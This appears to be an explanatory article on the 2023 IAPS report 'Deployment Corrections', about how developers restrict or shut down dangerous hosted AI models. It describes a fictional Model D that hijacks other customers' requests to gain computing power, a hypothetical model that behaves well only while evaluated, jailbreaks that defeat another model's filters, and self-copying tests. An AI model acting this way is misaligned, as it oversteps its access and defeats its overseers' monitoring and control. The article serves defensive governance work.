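# "Deployment Corrections": the 2023 IAPS report on incident response for frontier AI models

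## What is the report, and why would a released model need correcting?

*Deployment corrections*, by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, is a report on what artificial intelligence (AI) developers should do when a model that people are already using proves dangerous. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published it on 30 September 2023. The report adapts the procedures that computer-security teams follow during a break-in to a model that turns out to be capable of serious harm, or that someone has found a way to misuse. Its main audience is the few companies that build the most capable models, but it is also meant for the regulators and standard-setting bodies that might one day require those companies to plan ahead.

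According to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, IAPS only began publishing in late September 2023, with funding from Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to the effective altruism movement. The year before, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million for AI governance research. Although the report advises AI companies, none of them funded it, because IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations.

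### Terms and scope

A frontier AI model is a highly capable general-purpose model that could plausibly have capabilities dangerous to public safety. O'Brien and colleagues took this definition from a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who warned that any binding regulation would need a much more precise one. Outside users and programs usually access such a model through an API (application programming interface), while the model stays on servers that the developer or a partner runs. Some developers instead release open weights, meaning they publish the model's parameters for download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

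A deployment correction is an action that restricts or removes access to a model already in use, for some or all users or functions. Blocking one abusive account counts, and so does shutting the model down for everybody. Because these corrections require someone who can still restrict access, "Deployment Corrections" covers only models behind a controlled interface (its examples are GPT-4 and Claude) and leaves out open-weight models.

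"Deployment Corrections" is about catastrophic risk, meaning widespread and significant harm such as several million deaths, severe disruption of the global social and political order, or, at the extreme, human extinction. Many of the same actions would also work against less severe harms, and companies already used some of them in 2023, but the case for elaborate preparation rests on the extreme outcomes.

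### Tests before release, and talk of recalls

In mid-2023, most applied work on catastrophic risk from frontier models concerned testing before release. Evaluators would probe a new model for dangerous abilities, and the developer would decide how to respond to the results. O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what should happen after release. Several researchers had recommended monitoring models in use, but none had described in any depth what a company should do when one failed. O'Brien and colleagues accepted the emphasis on earlier testing, since safety engineers rightly prefer designing out a hazard to responding to an accident, but they wanted another layer of defence after release.

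Legislators had already begun to discuss recalling dangerous AI systems. The idea comes up repeatedly in *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of a hearing on 25 July 2023, at which three AI experts spoke to a US Senate subcommittee about the principles of regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted the law to force a recall whenever a system broke certain rules, with violations ranging from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build biological weapons. He argued that a company might go out of business if it had to keep its product off the market until it could demonstrate that the fault would never recur, so it would have a strong motive to understand its systems beforehand.

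Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, based his case for recalls on the weakness of safety tests. He told the senators that tests would ideally catch every danger before release, but that the science of measurement was still immature and developers would probably, at least once, wrongly judge a model safe. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, liked the idea of recalls. But as a state attorney general he had seen consumers ignore recall notices, so he wanted enforcement powers behind any AI recall.

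O'Brien and colleagues place their proposal in the context of this hearing, but it differs from a product recall. A car maker needs owners to bring their cars back, whereas the developer of a hosted model can cut off every user at the server without anyone's cooperation. This resolves Blumenthal's concern about consumers but doesn't address reluctant companies. The report is milder than Russell on that point, leaving the decision mainly with the developer while asking policymakers to explore incentives and mandates.

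### Danger that the tests missed

"Deployment Corrections" describes two ways a model could pose risks after release. The more obvious is that a danger was there before release but nobody found it. The report gives four reasons why pre-release assessment is unlikely to catch everything.

Methods for assessing a model's risks were immature in 2023, the range of possible uses was enormous, and nothing guaranteed that developers would design the tests well or apply them reliably. Amodei's testimony supports this point, and it carries some weight because his company sold such models. He told the senators that a developer could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, which creates the risk. Anthropic had just spent six months studying one kind of misuse with biosecurity experts, and he still warned that a test can look reliable and later prove unreliable.

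Some dangers also appear only in real-world use, because test environments are more limited by design. A deployed model interacts with other software, models and organisations. Malicious users try things the testers did not think of, and attackers target critical infrastructure that incorporates the model.

A deceptive model might also infer that it was being evaluated and behave well until it had passed. O'Brien and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, citing an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, and give no observed case. If a model did this, more tests of the same kind would produce more false reassurance, and the developer might get its first reliable evidence from how the model behaves in use.

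The last reason is that some harms take time to appear. People may need months to work out new methods of misuse, and job losses in critical industries could slowly leave a society more vulnerable. This is a good reason to doubt that early tests suffice, but a weaker one for deployment corrections in particular. "Deployment Corrections" more or less concedes this, since it leaves open which intervention would suit such slow, diffuse harms and whether restricting a model would be an effective response.

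O'Brien and colleagues cite several released models that behaved, or were used, in ways their makers had not intended, and argue that such surprises will matter more as models grow more capable. The claim that a future surprise could be catastrophic is a reasonable extrapolation from these cases, but the cases don't establish it. The report does not try to estimate how often a catastrophic flaw would go undetected before release.

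### A model that improves after release

Even if the tests were accurate when they were run, what people can do with a model may change while its weights stay the same. Researchers may connect it to outside tools or wrap it in agent software, which gives it a goal, a memory and a way to act step by step without a person prompting each move. They may automate the search for prompts that improve its output. The developer can also make the problem worse by releasing small updates without assessing each one.

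Such improvements are hard to predict and can arrive quickly compared with the months it takes to build a base model. They can also arrive after many other products already depend on the model.

Amodei also discussed AutoGPT, an early piece of agent software, at the Senate hearing. He described it as a way of commandeering chatbots, which weren't designed as agents, to take actions on the internet. He thought such systems were not very effective yet but might be an early example of what was coming. "Deployment Corrections" includes a scenario based on a similar idea. After a long period of safe commercial use, a fictional Company A gives in to customer requests and raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agent software like AutoGPT, which used to stop working a few minutes into each hour, can now run without interruption. Start-ups sell it to the public, and journalists soon discover opposition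 forces using the agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. Meanwhile, a network of agents, prompted by someone unknown, is collecting trade secrets about American computer chips.

The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an incident is. It does show how small the change can be. The company altered a usage limit, which few people would consider a change to the model, but anyone who assessed the model under the old limit would have examined a much weaker product.

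This seems the stronger of the two arguments for being able to act after release. Better testing could reduce the number of dangers that developers overlook, but it is much harder to see how any test could cover a tool that nobody has built yet. "Deployment Corrections" suggests that assessing such risks in advance may be infeasible.

### The procedure borrowed from computer security

Incident response is the planned process by which an organisation prepares for, detects, contains and recovers from a security failure. The report's version follows the one in the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Special Publication 800-61, Revision 2), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012.

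The guide describes a cycle of four phases. First, an organisation prepares by training a response team, acquiring tools and using a risk assessment to choose protective controls. These controls can't remove all risk, so the second phase is detection and analysis. The third is containment, eradication and recovery, during which the team often returns to detection and analysis. For example, while removing malicious software from one machine, it checks whether others are infected. Finally, the organisation writes up what the incident cost, what caused it and how to prevent another, and uses those lessons to prepare for future incidents.

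Like NIST, O'Brien and colleagues use four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. NIST groups recovery with containment, but they move it to the final stage, alongside the review of what went wrong. The change suits AI models because somebody ought to have to justify putting a dangerous model back into service, whereas restoring a cleaned server is mostly a technical matter.

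To staff this work, "Deployment Corrections" suggests a security operations centre (SOC), a dedicated team that monitors for security incidents and responds to them, usually around the clock. Its analysts go through logs of system activity using automated tools, and adjust the alerts to catch real incidents without raising too many false alarms. They also collect threat intelligence, which is outside information about how attackers operate. At an AI developer, this might include new tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, or signs of dangerous behaviour in AI systems elsewhere. Under the report's proposal, the team doesn't have to be called a SOC. A trust and safety team, which handles abuse and harmful content at many technology companies, could do much of the work, provided the company can state who is responsible.

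The analogy with cybersecurity is imperfect because "Deployment Corrections" borrows the procedure but broadens the definition of an incident. NIST's current guidance follows US law in defining an incident as an event that unlawfully jeopardises information or an information system, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. Coaxing a pathogen design out of a model fits that definition. But O'Brien and colleagues also want to cover harm that arises from proper use by an authorised user.

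NIST has since replaced the 2012 guide with a third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which drops the circular model. It explains that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and recovery usually took a day or two, so a separate team could handle each one and pass on its lessons at the end. By 2025 incidents were frequent and did far more damage, and recovery often took weeks or months. In the new model, three functions cover ongoing risk management (Govern, Identify and Protect) and three cover the incident itself (Detect, Respond and Recover). Organizations can apply lessons to any of the six at any time.

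The borrowed cycle still works as a list of tasks, but its account of timing is dated. Nelson and colleagues match every phase of the old cycle to functions in the new model, and they advise organisations to use whichever life-cycle model suits them best. They also say that larger and more technology-dependent organisations are likely to gain more from a model that emphasises continuous improvement, and frontier AI developers surely fit that description. O'Brien and colleagues had already moved partway towards such a model by having developers use monitoring data to update their picture of possible threats without waiting for an incident to end.

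"Deployment Corrections" refers readers to NIST's 2012 guide for how to rank incidents by priority and how to conduct a review afterwards. NIST left the detailed instructions out of the revision that replaced the guide, on the grounds that they change too often for a single static publication, so a company that follows the report's references today will find a superseded text.

### Tay, Galactica and the cost of waiting

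Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, in 2022 because it made things up. "Deployment Corrections" reports that Tay lasted 16 hours and Galactica three days, and takes the two cases as a sign that shutdown is not uncommon when a model malfunctions.

"Deployment Corrections" cautions against taking much comfort from these two cases. Both models were available so briefly that hardly anyone could have built anything on them, so withdrawing them did little more to each company than end an experiment and cause some embarrassment. The report predicts that dependence on a model will grow as more people adopt it and put it to more sensitive uses. Shutting it down would then break other companies' products, and in some industries the interruption could itself be deadly. Customers, shareholders and possibly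 even regulators may press the developer to leave the model running.

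## What does the report tell a developer to do when a model proves dangerous?

A developer that fears the cost of shutting down a model needs milder measures to try first. O'Brien and colleagues list 20 ways to restrict a model, in five categories, and expect developers to combine them to suit the danger. They hope companies will act sooner, and as a precaution, if they can do so without cutting off every customer.

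| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups; admit only particular people or groups |
| Frequency of use | Cap the model's calls to other software; cap prompts; cap the number of users; cap the number of applications built on the model |
| Capabilities or features | Shorten the context window; reset sessions; limit fine-tuning; filter outputs; remove dangerous capabilities; limit how many users one copy of the model deals with; limit autonomy |
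| Use cases | Prohibit high-stakes applications; narrow the model to particular tasks; limit its use of tools |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market; power it off; decommission it; forbid redeployment until independent reviewers approve |

Much of this comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), in which Shevlane and colleagues listed features of a deployment that a developer could adjust based on test results, such as the number of users and the model's access to tools. O'Brien and colleagues added shutdown and a way to separate trusted users from the rest to this list.

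Restrictions on users suit a danger that comes from identifiable people. A blocklist bars named users and has almost no effect on innocent customers. It fails when the developer can't tell who the culprits are, which is a particular problem if they reach the model through another company's product. An allowlist limits access to named users. It works even against unknown attackers, but everyone else loses the service.

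A cap on prompts suits harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. In the scenario about runaway agents, Company A also uses a cap, restoring its old hourly limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved. A cap restricts heavy users, but someone who asks a few questions a day may not notice it, so it does little against a person who needs only one dangerous answer.

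A developer can filter the model's outputs with software that blocks any answer resembling malware or a viral genome, though some legitimate virologists and security researchers will lose answers too. Shortening the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, weakens the model more generally and breaks any product whose prompts exceed the new limit. The developer can also try to train a dangerous ability out of the model, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous outputs and does not remove the ability.

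Use-case restrictions burden particular industries. A developer might forbid using its model in self-driving cars but still allow it for drafting letters. To enforce such a rule, the developer has to know who its customers are and what they do. Limits on tool use suit a model that could do harm by browsing the web or operating other software, but they disable products that rely on those abilities.

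### Shutdown and rollback

Shutdown can take four forms. Full market removal withdraws the model from customers, but the developer can still run it to find out what went wrong. Powering off cuts the electricity to the part of the data centre that hosts the model, so nobody can run it there. Decommissioning deletes or physically destroys the model and its associated data or systems, and is meant to be permanent. A moratorium applies to a model that is already off and bars the developer from redeploying it until independent reviewers agree.

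O'Brien and colleagues give little guidance on choosing between these forms. Market removal looks sufficient when customers are misusing the model. Powering off matters more when the model itself is causing the harm, because it might keep acting after customers lose access.

In one scenario, attackers use another company's leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on Company C's model, which then gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. Company C considers keeping the service open to approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could hack into those accounts and continue, so it removes the model from the market.

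The taxonomy has no separate row for rollback, replacing the current version of a model with an earlier one. Rollback appears mainly as a type of fallback, meaning an older model, other software or a human operator that takes over when a developer restricts a model. It is probably the least disruptive drastic option for many customers, since they keep a working, if weaker, model. But it is safe only if the earlier version lacks the fault, so market removal can extend to previous versions. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that in some areas, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be wiser to limit AI's involvement from the start than to rely on a fallback.

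### Four stages, and a pathogen

In the preparation stage, the developer works out which responses it would use in a crisis and when. It begins with threat models, which trace each possible catastrophe to particular weaknesses, such as a malicious insider or a flaw in access controls. It then sets triggers, which are conditions chosen in advance for raising an alert or starting a deployment correction. It writes a response plan that says who does what, and agrees fallbacks with customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous. Staff train for the most likely and the worst events, and learn a general procedure for odd behaviour that nobody has foreseen.

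O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that makes biological weapons easier to design and puts the task within reach of more people. The company calls an emergency meeting if there is demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, or if someone uses similar capabilities to design a harmless biological agent. It decides to restrict the model to an allowlist of safety-critical users. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation of the model until the company has fixed the problem.

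The trigger for harmless agents lets the company act before anyone has designed a weapon, but legitimate science will sometimes set it off. Neither trigger is precise enough for software to apply as written, so a person has to judge what counts as demonstrable evidence or as a similar capability.

During monitoring and analysis, the company looks for signs that a trigger condition has been met. It retests updated versions of the model, scans prompts and answers, and collects reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Monitoring the model's internal processing for anomalies could give even earlier warning, but in 2023 this research was at an early stage. Analysts then separate real incidents from authorised security tests and false alarms, and report serious cases to the head of the SOC and, if necessary, to the chief information security officer.

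Most alarms will probably be false, because real attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch about ten dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Conventional computer security has the same problem. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. They report that overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alerts or skim them by severity, which leaves blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit.

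O'Brien and colleagues worry about alert fatigue, where people who have seen false alarms assume the next one is false too, and about automatic triggers that withdraw a model unnecessarily. They suggest grading both the alerts and the responses. A company might filter outputs on slight evidence, because a mistake does little harm, but require much stronger evidence for a shutdown. This seems sensible, though it helps least when the first clear sign of trouble is already a catastrophe.

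Execution begins once staff confirm a serious incident. The developer alerts government agencies and any companies whose models may share the fault, judges the severity, and moves safety-critical customers to their fallbacks. It also has to contain the incident by limiting the damage and remedy it by removing the cause.

If a user is designing a pathogen, disabling the account may be enough to contain the incident. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but restricting the model to a few approved customers may still stop other people from doing the same. Remediation means removing the capability, or training the model not to produce such designs, and then checking that the repair works and hasn't created new faults. This can be slow, and in the Company A scenario the cap on prompts stays in place for several months.

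Security teams sometimes delay containment to learn who an intruder is and what he wants. NIST's 2025 guide also tells organisations to weigh quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker. A developer probably couldn't justify that delay while someone was designing a pathogen with its model.

In the last stage, recovery and follow-up, the company decides whether to restore the model. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring any model that is demonstrably capable of catastrophic failure. The company should test the repaired model extensively, ideally with outside auditors and red teams, who try to make it misbehave. If no fix is robust enough, the company should consider alternatives such as decommissioning. O'Brien and colleagues don't say how high the bar should be, and they list the requirements for redeployment among their open research questions. Setting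 those requirements is difficult because the company may have to rely on the same kinds of tests that missed the danger the first time.

Meanwhile the company notifies customers, starting with the safety-critical ones, and considers refunds or credits. It also reviews what caused the incident and why its threat models missed it. Outsiders might join the review, possibly even competitors, because they know the field.

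### Who may decide

O'Brien and colleagues decline to recommend how a company should divide the authority to restrict a model, but they discuss what it should consider, including how much to automate. A filter has to block a pathogen design before the user sees it, since the damage may be irreversible afterwards. Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the developer's control, has to be blocked in advance for the same reason. Automated systems can also fail faster than people can react. In 2012, a fault in trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But automatic rules cover only situations that someone foresaw, so people need the power to act even when nothing has crossed a threshold.

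*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, proposes a similar division of labour, in which automatic systems handle collisions and other rapid physical hazards, and people handle ambiguous, high-stakes decisions that leave enough time to think. It also cautions that an emergency button offers little protection if the operator lacks information, training or time.

The company must also decide how many people can order a restriction. Toyota let every worker on its production line pause it by pulling an Andon cord. Amazon lets customer-service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. Giving more people this authority makes it more likely that someone will act in time, but also that someone will act by mistake. Mistakenly restricting a model that emergency services depend on would do more harm than mistakenly pausing a production line.

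Vaccine trials may be a better precedent. When a participant in a COVID-19 trial fell ill, either the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. Restarting it required an investigation and a review by regulators, and AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one of its trials. This made trials much easier to stop than to restart, which fits the high bar for redeploying a model.

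Finally, a response plan can be binding or leave room for discretion. Companies can hard-code some protocols, such as output filters. To bind the decisions that people make, O'Brien and colleagues suggest voluntary commitments, penalties or legal mandates. American rules already require incident-response plans in health care and finance, and nuclear and chemical operators have to submit emergency or security plans to the government. A binding plan helps prevent a company from avoiding a shutdown because it would be expensive, while discretion helps when the people who wrote the plan have misjudged the danger.

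Much of this remains up to each company. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares rules on halting AI systems, notes that NIST asks organisations in its AI risk management framework to assign responsibility for deactivating systems, but the framework gives no outside body authority to deactivate them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe AI incident response as fragmented and sometimes improvised. They call for clear authority to take disruptive action, and for playbooks that cover when to cut off API access or roll a model back.

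### A fault at one in the morning

The most detailed scenario in "Deployment Corrections" concerns Model D, a fictional language model with internet access that has been in public use for a week. A user gives one running copy the goal of developing a universal antiviral. To get more computing power, the copy hacks into the channel that carries customers' requests to other copies, replaces those requests with parts of its own problem, and reads the answers.

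Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of the model's answers have nothing to do with what the customer asked. Over the next hour the figure rises to about 30%. Only about a tenth of these answers reach a person who could mark them as unsatisfactory, because the rest go straight into automated systems.

The developer has set an automatic limit of 3% on unsatisfactory responses. When complaints reach that limit, the API closes to everyone except a small allowlist of essential users. O'Brien and colleagues don't specify what the 3% is a share of. Suppose it is a share of all requests, everyone who sees an unrelated answer complains, and nobody complains about anything else. The complaint rate is then 1.5% in the first hour (a tenth of 15%) and reaches 3% only once the fault has doubled, at around 3 a.m.

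The result depends on these assumptions. If only half the viewers complained, the signal would be 1.5% even when 30% of answers were wrong, and the restriction would not start. If instead the limit applied only to answers that people saw, and people saw the same proportion of good and bad answers, the signal would be 15% in the first hour and would exceed the limit almost at once.

Lowering the limit to 1.5% of all requests would save about an hour but cause more false alarms. If 1% of requests drew complaints on an ordinary day, an unpopular update that drew complaints on another 0.5% would needlessly shut out nearly every customer. Alerting an engineer at 1.5% and restricting access at 3% would avoid some of this. Monitoring for sudden changes in what customers ask about might help more. The hijacked requests all concerned biology, so such a monitor could have raised the alarm before enough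 customers complained.

After the API closes to most customers, the essential users still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. Restricting customers doesn't contain the fault, because the model is causing it. The SOC team notices the biological theme and asks a few customers whether they sent such requests. By 5 a.m. the team concludes that a hack has occurred, but it doesn't yet know that Model D is responsible.

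The chief executive and the chief information security officer are asleep. About four hours after the fault began, the SOC team's leader consults the playbook and orders an emergency shutdown without further authorisation, because the risk is high, the problem is widespread and nobody knows the cause. If the team had needed permission, Model D would have kept running with internet access while they woke an executive and explained the evidence.

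NIST's 2025 guide says that an incident-response policy should name the roles with authority to shut systems down, but it lets senior leaders keep that decision for critical services. A developer that leaves the decision to senior leaders needs one who is always reachable, or a rule that passes the authority down when nobody answers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend planning the chain of command for this case. The duty team probably also needs to be assured that the company won't punish an honest mistake, since few employees would otherwise risk switching off a major product on incomplete evidence.

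Tests later show that Model D hacked the requests itself. The company keeps the model off, cancels its planned fine-tuning runs, and refuses to roll back to any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same. It then presses other developers to accept two limits until someone has designed a suitable test for such behaviour: no internet access for existing models trained with more than 70% of the computing power used for Model D, and no release of new models above that threshold. O'Brien and colleagues don't explain why they chose 70%, and a competitor with a profitable model just above the threshold would surely dispute it.

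## What does the report recommend, and what could stop it from working?

The developer of Model D could shut the model down because it still controlled access. O'Brien and colleagues call that control a prerequisite and make it the first of their four recommendations. They also want developers to build teams that can carry out deployment corrections, write these corrections into contracts with downstream users (the people and companies that use a model or build products on it), and coordinate with competitors and governments.

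### Keeping control of the weights

A developer that wants to restrict a model has to control every place where the model runs. If a partner company holds a copy of the weights, the two need an agreement that requires the partner to follow the developer's decisions. Otherwise the developer could close its own API while the partner kept serving the same model. O'Brien and colleagues also ask policymakers to explore whether they could require such control for high-risk models. In 2023 the researchers did not know whether regulation could do this, and they called the question a high priority for research.

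Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights. On a hosted service, a prompt typically passes through an account check, a usage counter and a safety filter, all on servers that the developer or its partner runs. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without any of these. Blocklists and allowlists stop working because there are no accounts to check, and the developer can't count or cap prompts. The user can also leave out the output filter, since it is a separate program.

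Training an open model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, but users can retrain it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that users can often remove safeguards easily. The developer can ban high-stakes uses only through the licence and has no way to check compliance. Shutting the model down affects only the developer's own servers, and after a rollback users can keep the version they already have. An article on the IAPS toolkit in Tech Policy Press (2024) described the ability to use it on open models as "minimal or non-existent".

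Stolen weights create the same problem, though on a smaller scale at first, because the developer's restrictions still apply to everyone without the stolen copy. An attacker could break in and copy the files, or reverse-engineer the model. More speculatively, a model could copy itself to other machines, as a computer worm does. In early 2023, ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities, found that GPT-4 and Claude did not appear able to do this, although they could complete many of the necessary steps. O'Brien and colleagues leave preventing theft to security experts.

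Google had already published the weights of its Gemma models when Gemma invented criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from the senator's office, said the model had also made up links to fake news articles. *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), from Android Authority, reported that Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models, and that Google said it had not intended consumers to ask Gemma factual questions.

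Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it with the same fault. The removal probably kept the model away from casual users, who were the most likely to take its answers as fact, but it would have done little to stop someone who wanted the model to misbehave.

A hosted model is much easier to withdraw. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day and left its other models running. This shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted frontier model from everyone within hours. It is weak evidence about whether a developer would choose to,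 because the government forced the withdrawal and Anthropic played down the danger behind it.

### What cloud providers could still do

O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial remedy for model weights that are no longer under the developer's control. Most large AI deployments run on computers owned by cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, because large models need a lot of memory and renting capacity is usually cheapest. A cloud provider could therefore shut down a dangerous copy that the developer can't access.

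The provider would first have to find the copy. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much computing power each customer uses. They could check the identity of heavy users, such as a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. After an incident, investigators would try to trace the harmful output to a data centre, perhaps using a watermark. The provider would then identify the customer and shut down the model. Similarly, authorities already take down the servers of anonymous websites that sell illegal drugs, even when they don't know who runs the sites.

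This works only if the copy is on a cooperative provider's machines, and many copies won't be. People can privately own a server or a graphics chip that runs a model. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), reports that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top on a general capability index, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. A host in another country may ignore the request, and altering a copy may make it harder to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues concede that methods for tracing incidents to a provider and verifying a hosted model's identity need more development.

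The remedy also works much better against some dangers than others. Flooding a country with misinformation takes a lot of computing power over a long time, which a provider could notice. Someone who wants one pathogen design may need only one copy of the model for an afternoon, which is harder to notice.

### When another company loses control

Company C had followed the first recommendation by keeping its own weights, and its filters prevented misuse for six months after release. Then OpenModel, a model from another developer, Company B, leaked. Within a week, people were using OpenModel to write prompts that got past Company C's filters, and they found holes faster than Company C could patch them. Automatic monitoring removed users whose attacks it detected, but it missed many attacks.

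After withdrawing Model C, Company C gets its own copy of OpenModel and uses it to train better detection systems. It tests the repaired service, restores it, and starts tracking new open models as possible threats. This is a sensible recovery, but Company C cannot control the tools that people use to attack its model. OpenModel stays in circulation, and the next leak or release could start the problem again.

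Open-weight models have since become strong enough to make the scenario more plausible. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on one index and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat wider. Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, and Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate of four to seven months by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

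These figures suggest that, within months of releasing a model, a developer in Company C's position could expect attackers to have a capable open-weight model to use against it. However, none of the figures measures how well one model can defeat another's filters.

The same gap limits what any withdrawal can achieve. O'Brien and colleagues worried in 2023 that open models would gain whatever ability had prompted a correction. If the gap is three to seven months, withdrawing a model may delay the spread of that ability by only that long, or less if the model has already been on sale for a while. The delay could still be valuable, for example for fixing the software flaws that a model has learned to exploit.

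Testing an open model before release matters even more because nobody can reliably correct it afterward. In August 2026, the US government seemed undecided about whether to include open models in its voluntary testing scheme. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the scheme would exclude them. Eight days later, PYMNTS (2026), in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, described reported preparations to include the powerful ones.

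### The case for publishing weights anyway

Supporters of open weights see the developer's loss of control as a benefit. In his introduction to Mozilla's report, chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. He writes that none of these people asked permission and that they own what they use. He compares the AI industry to the period when one company tried to control how people reached the web.

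Open weights also help research, because outsiders can examine and alter a model in ways that an ordinary API doesn't allow. O'Brien and colleagues accept good reasons for giving outsiders more than superficial access, but they think a developer can provide some of it without publishing the weights. For instance, the developer could let approved auditors fine-tune the full model while everyone else uses a restricted version.

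This is a fairly good answer to the argument about research, although a developer that chooses its own critics may leave out the most hostile ones. It doesn't answer Krikorian, who wants people to have models that nobody can take away, because a deployment correction requires that somebody can. The Fable 5 order helps his case, since customers all over the world lost a product because of a decision in Washington. How much weight his objection deserves depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. The freedom to keep running an open model doesn't seem worth the risk if the model could help someone kill millions of people. But if the realistic harms are closer to Gemma's false allegations, it may be more dangerous to let only a few companies and governments shut models off.

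Proposals to restrict open models have met strong resistance. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions in the United States. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would defeat the purpose of open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse within the US. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted policymakers to explore a general requirement to keep control of frontier weights, but given this opposition, the US looks unlikely to adopt one for now.

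### Teams that see only part of the picture

The second recommendation is to set up or expand a team that runs deployment corrections, with its own playbook, thresholds for action and a way to alert senior managers and the government. This team can respond only to problems it can detect. A model may run in the developer's own data centre, at a partner such as Microsoft (in OpenAI's case) or on rented machines, and its answers may appear inside other companies' products, such as Slack. The developer knows which company holds each account but often doesn't know who is using the model.

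Suppose someone breaks the design of a pathogen into 20 harmless-looking questions and asks five of them through each of four products. Each product's maker sees only five questions. The developer receives all 20, but they come from four customers and are mixed in with millions of others. Spreading the questions over several months would make them even harder to connect. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about patient hackers, who leave so much time between steps that defenders don't link the steps.

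O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers keep records of who can access a model and how, who holds a full copy, and where each copy runs. Developers should also arrange secure ways for partners to share data. More companies would then handle the contents of private conversations, so the researchers suggest encryption tools to limit the intrusion. More data also means more work for analysts, whose job already has a reputation for burnout and high turnover.

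A developer can use the milder restrictions only if it has already collected the right information about its users. In the Fable 5 order, the government asked for a restriction on foreign nationals only. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everybody. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

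### Contracts and dependence

The third recommendation is to tell downstream users in advance that the developer may restrict the model, and to require them to maintain fallbacks, especially in critical infrastructure. Without such terms, a developer could face penalties under an ordinary service contract for acting safely. For example, a contract that guarantees 99.9% availability over a 30-day month would allow about 43 minutes of downtime, so an overnight precautionary shutdown would breach it.

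O'Brien and colleagues therefore want exceptions for extraordinary situations, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model quickly. They also suggest settling compensation before release. Individual subscribers might get credit for the lost time, and businesses might get money for their losses. Generous compensation makes customers more willing to accept the terms, but it also makes every shutdown more expensive for the developer. They therefore want companies to make sure the cost won't deter a necessary correction.

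A contract can determine who pays for an outage, but it can't keep a hospital's software running during one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that customers may ignore a requirement to maintain a fallback, or build an inadequate one. A scheduled rehearsal, in which the developer cuts off a customer's access for an hour at a quiet time, would probably reveal more about whether the fallback works than a contract clause would.

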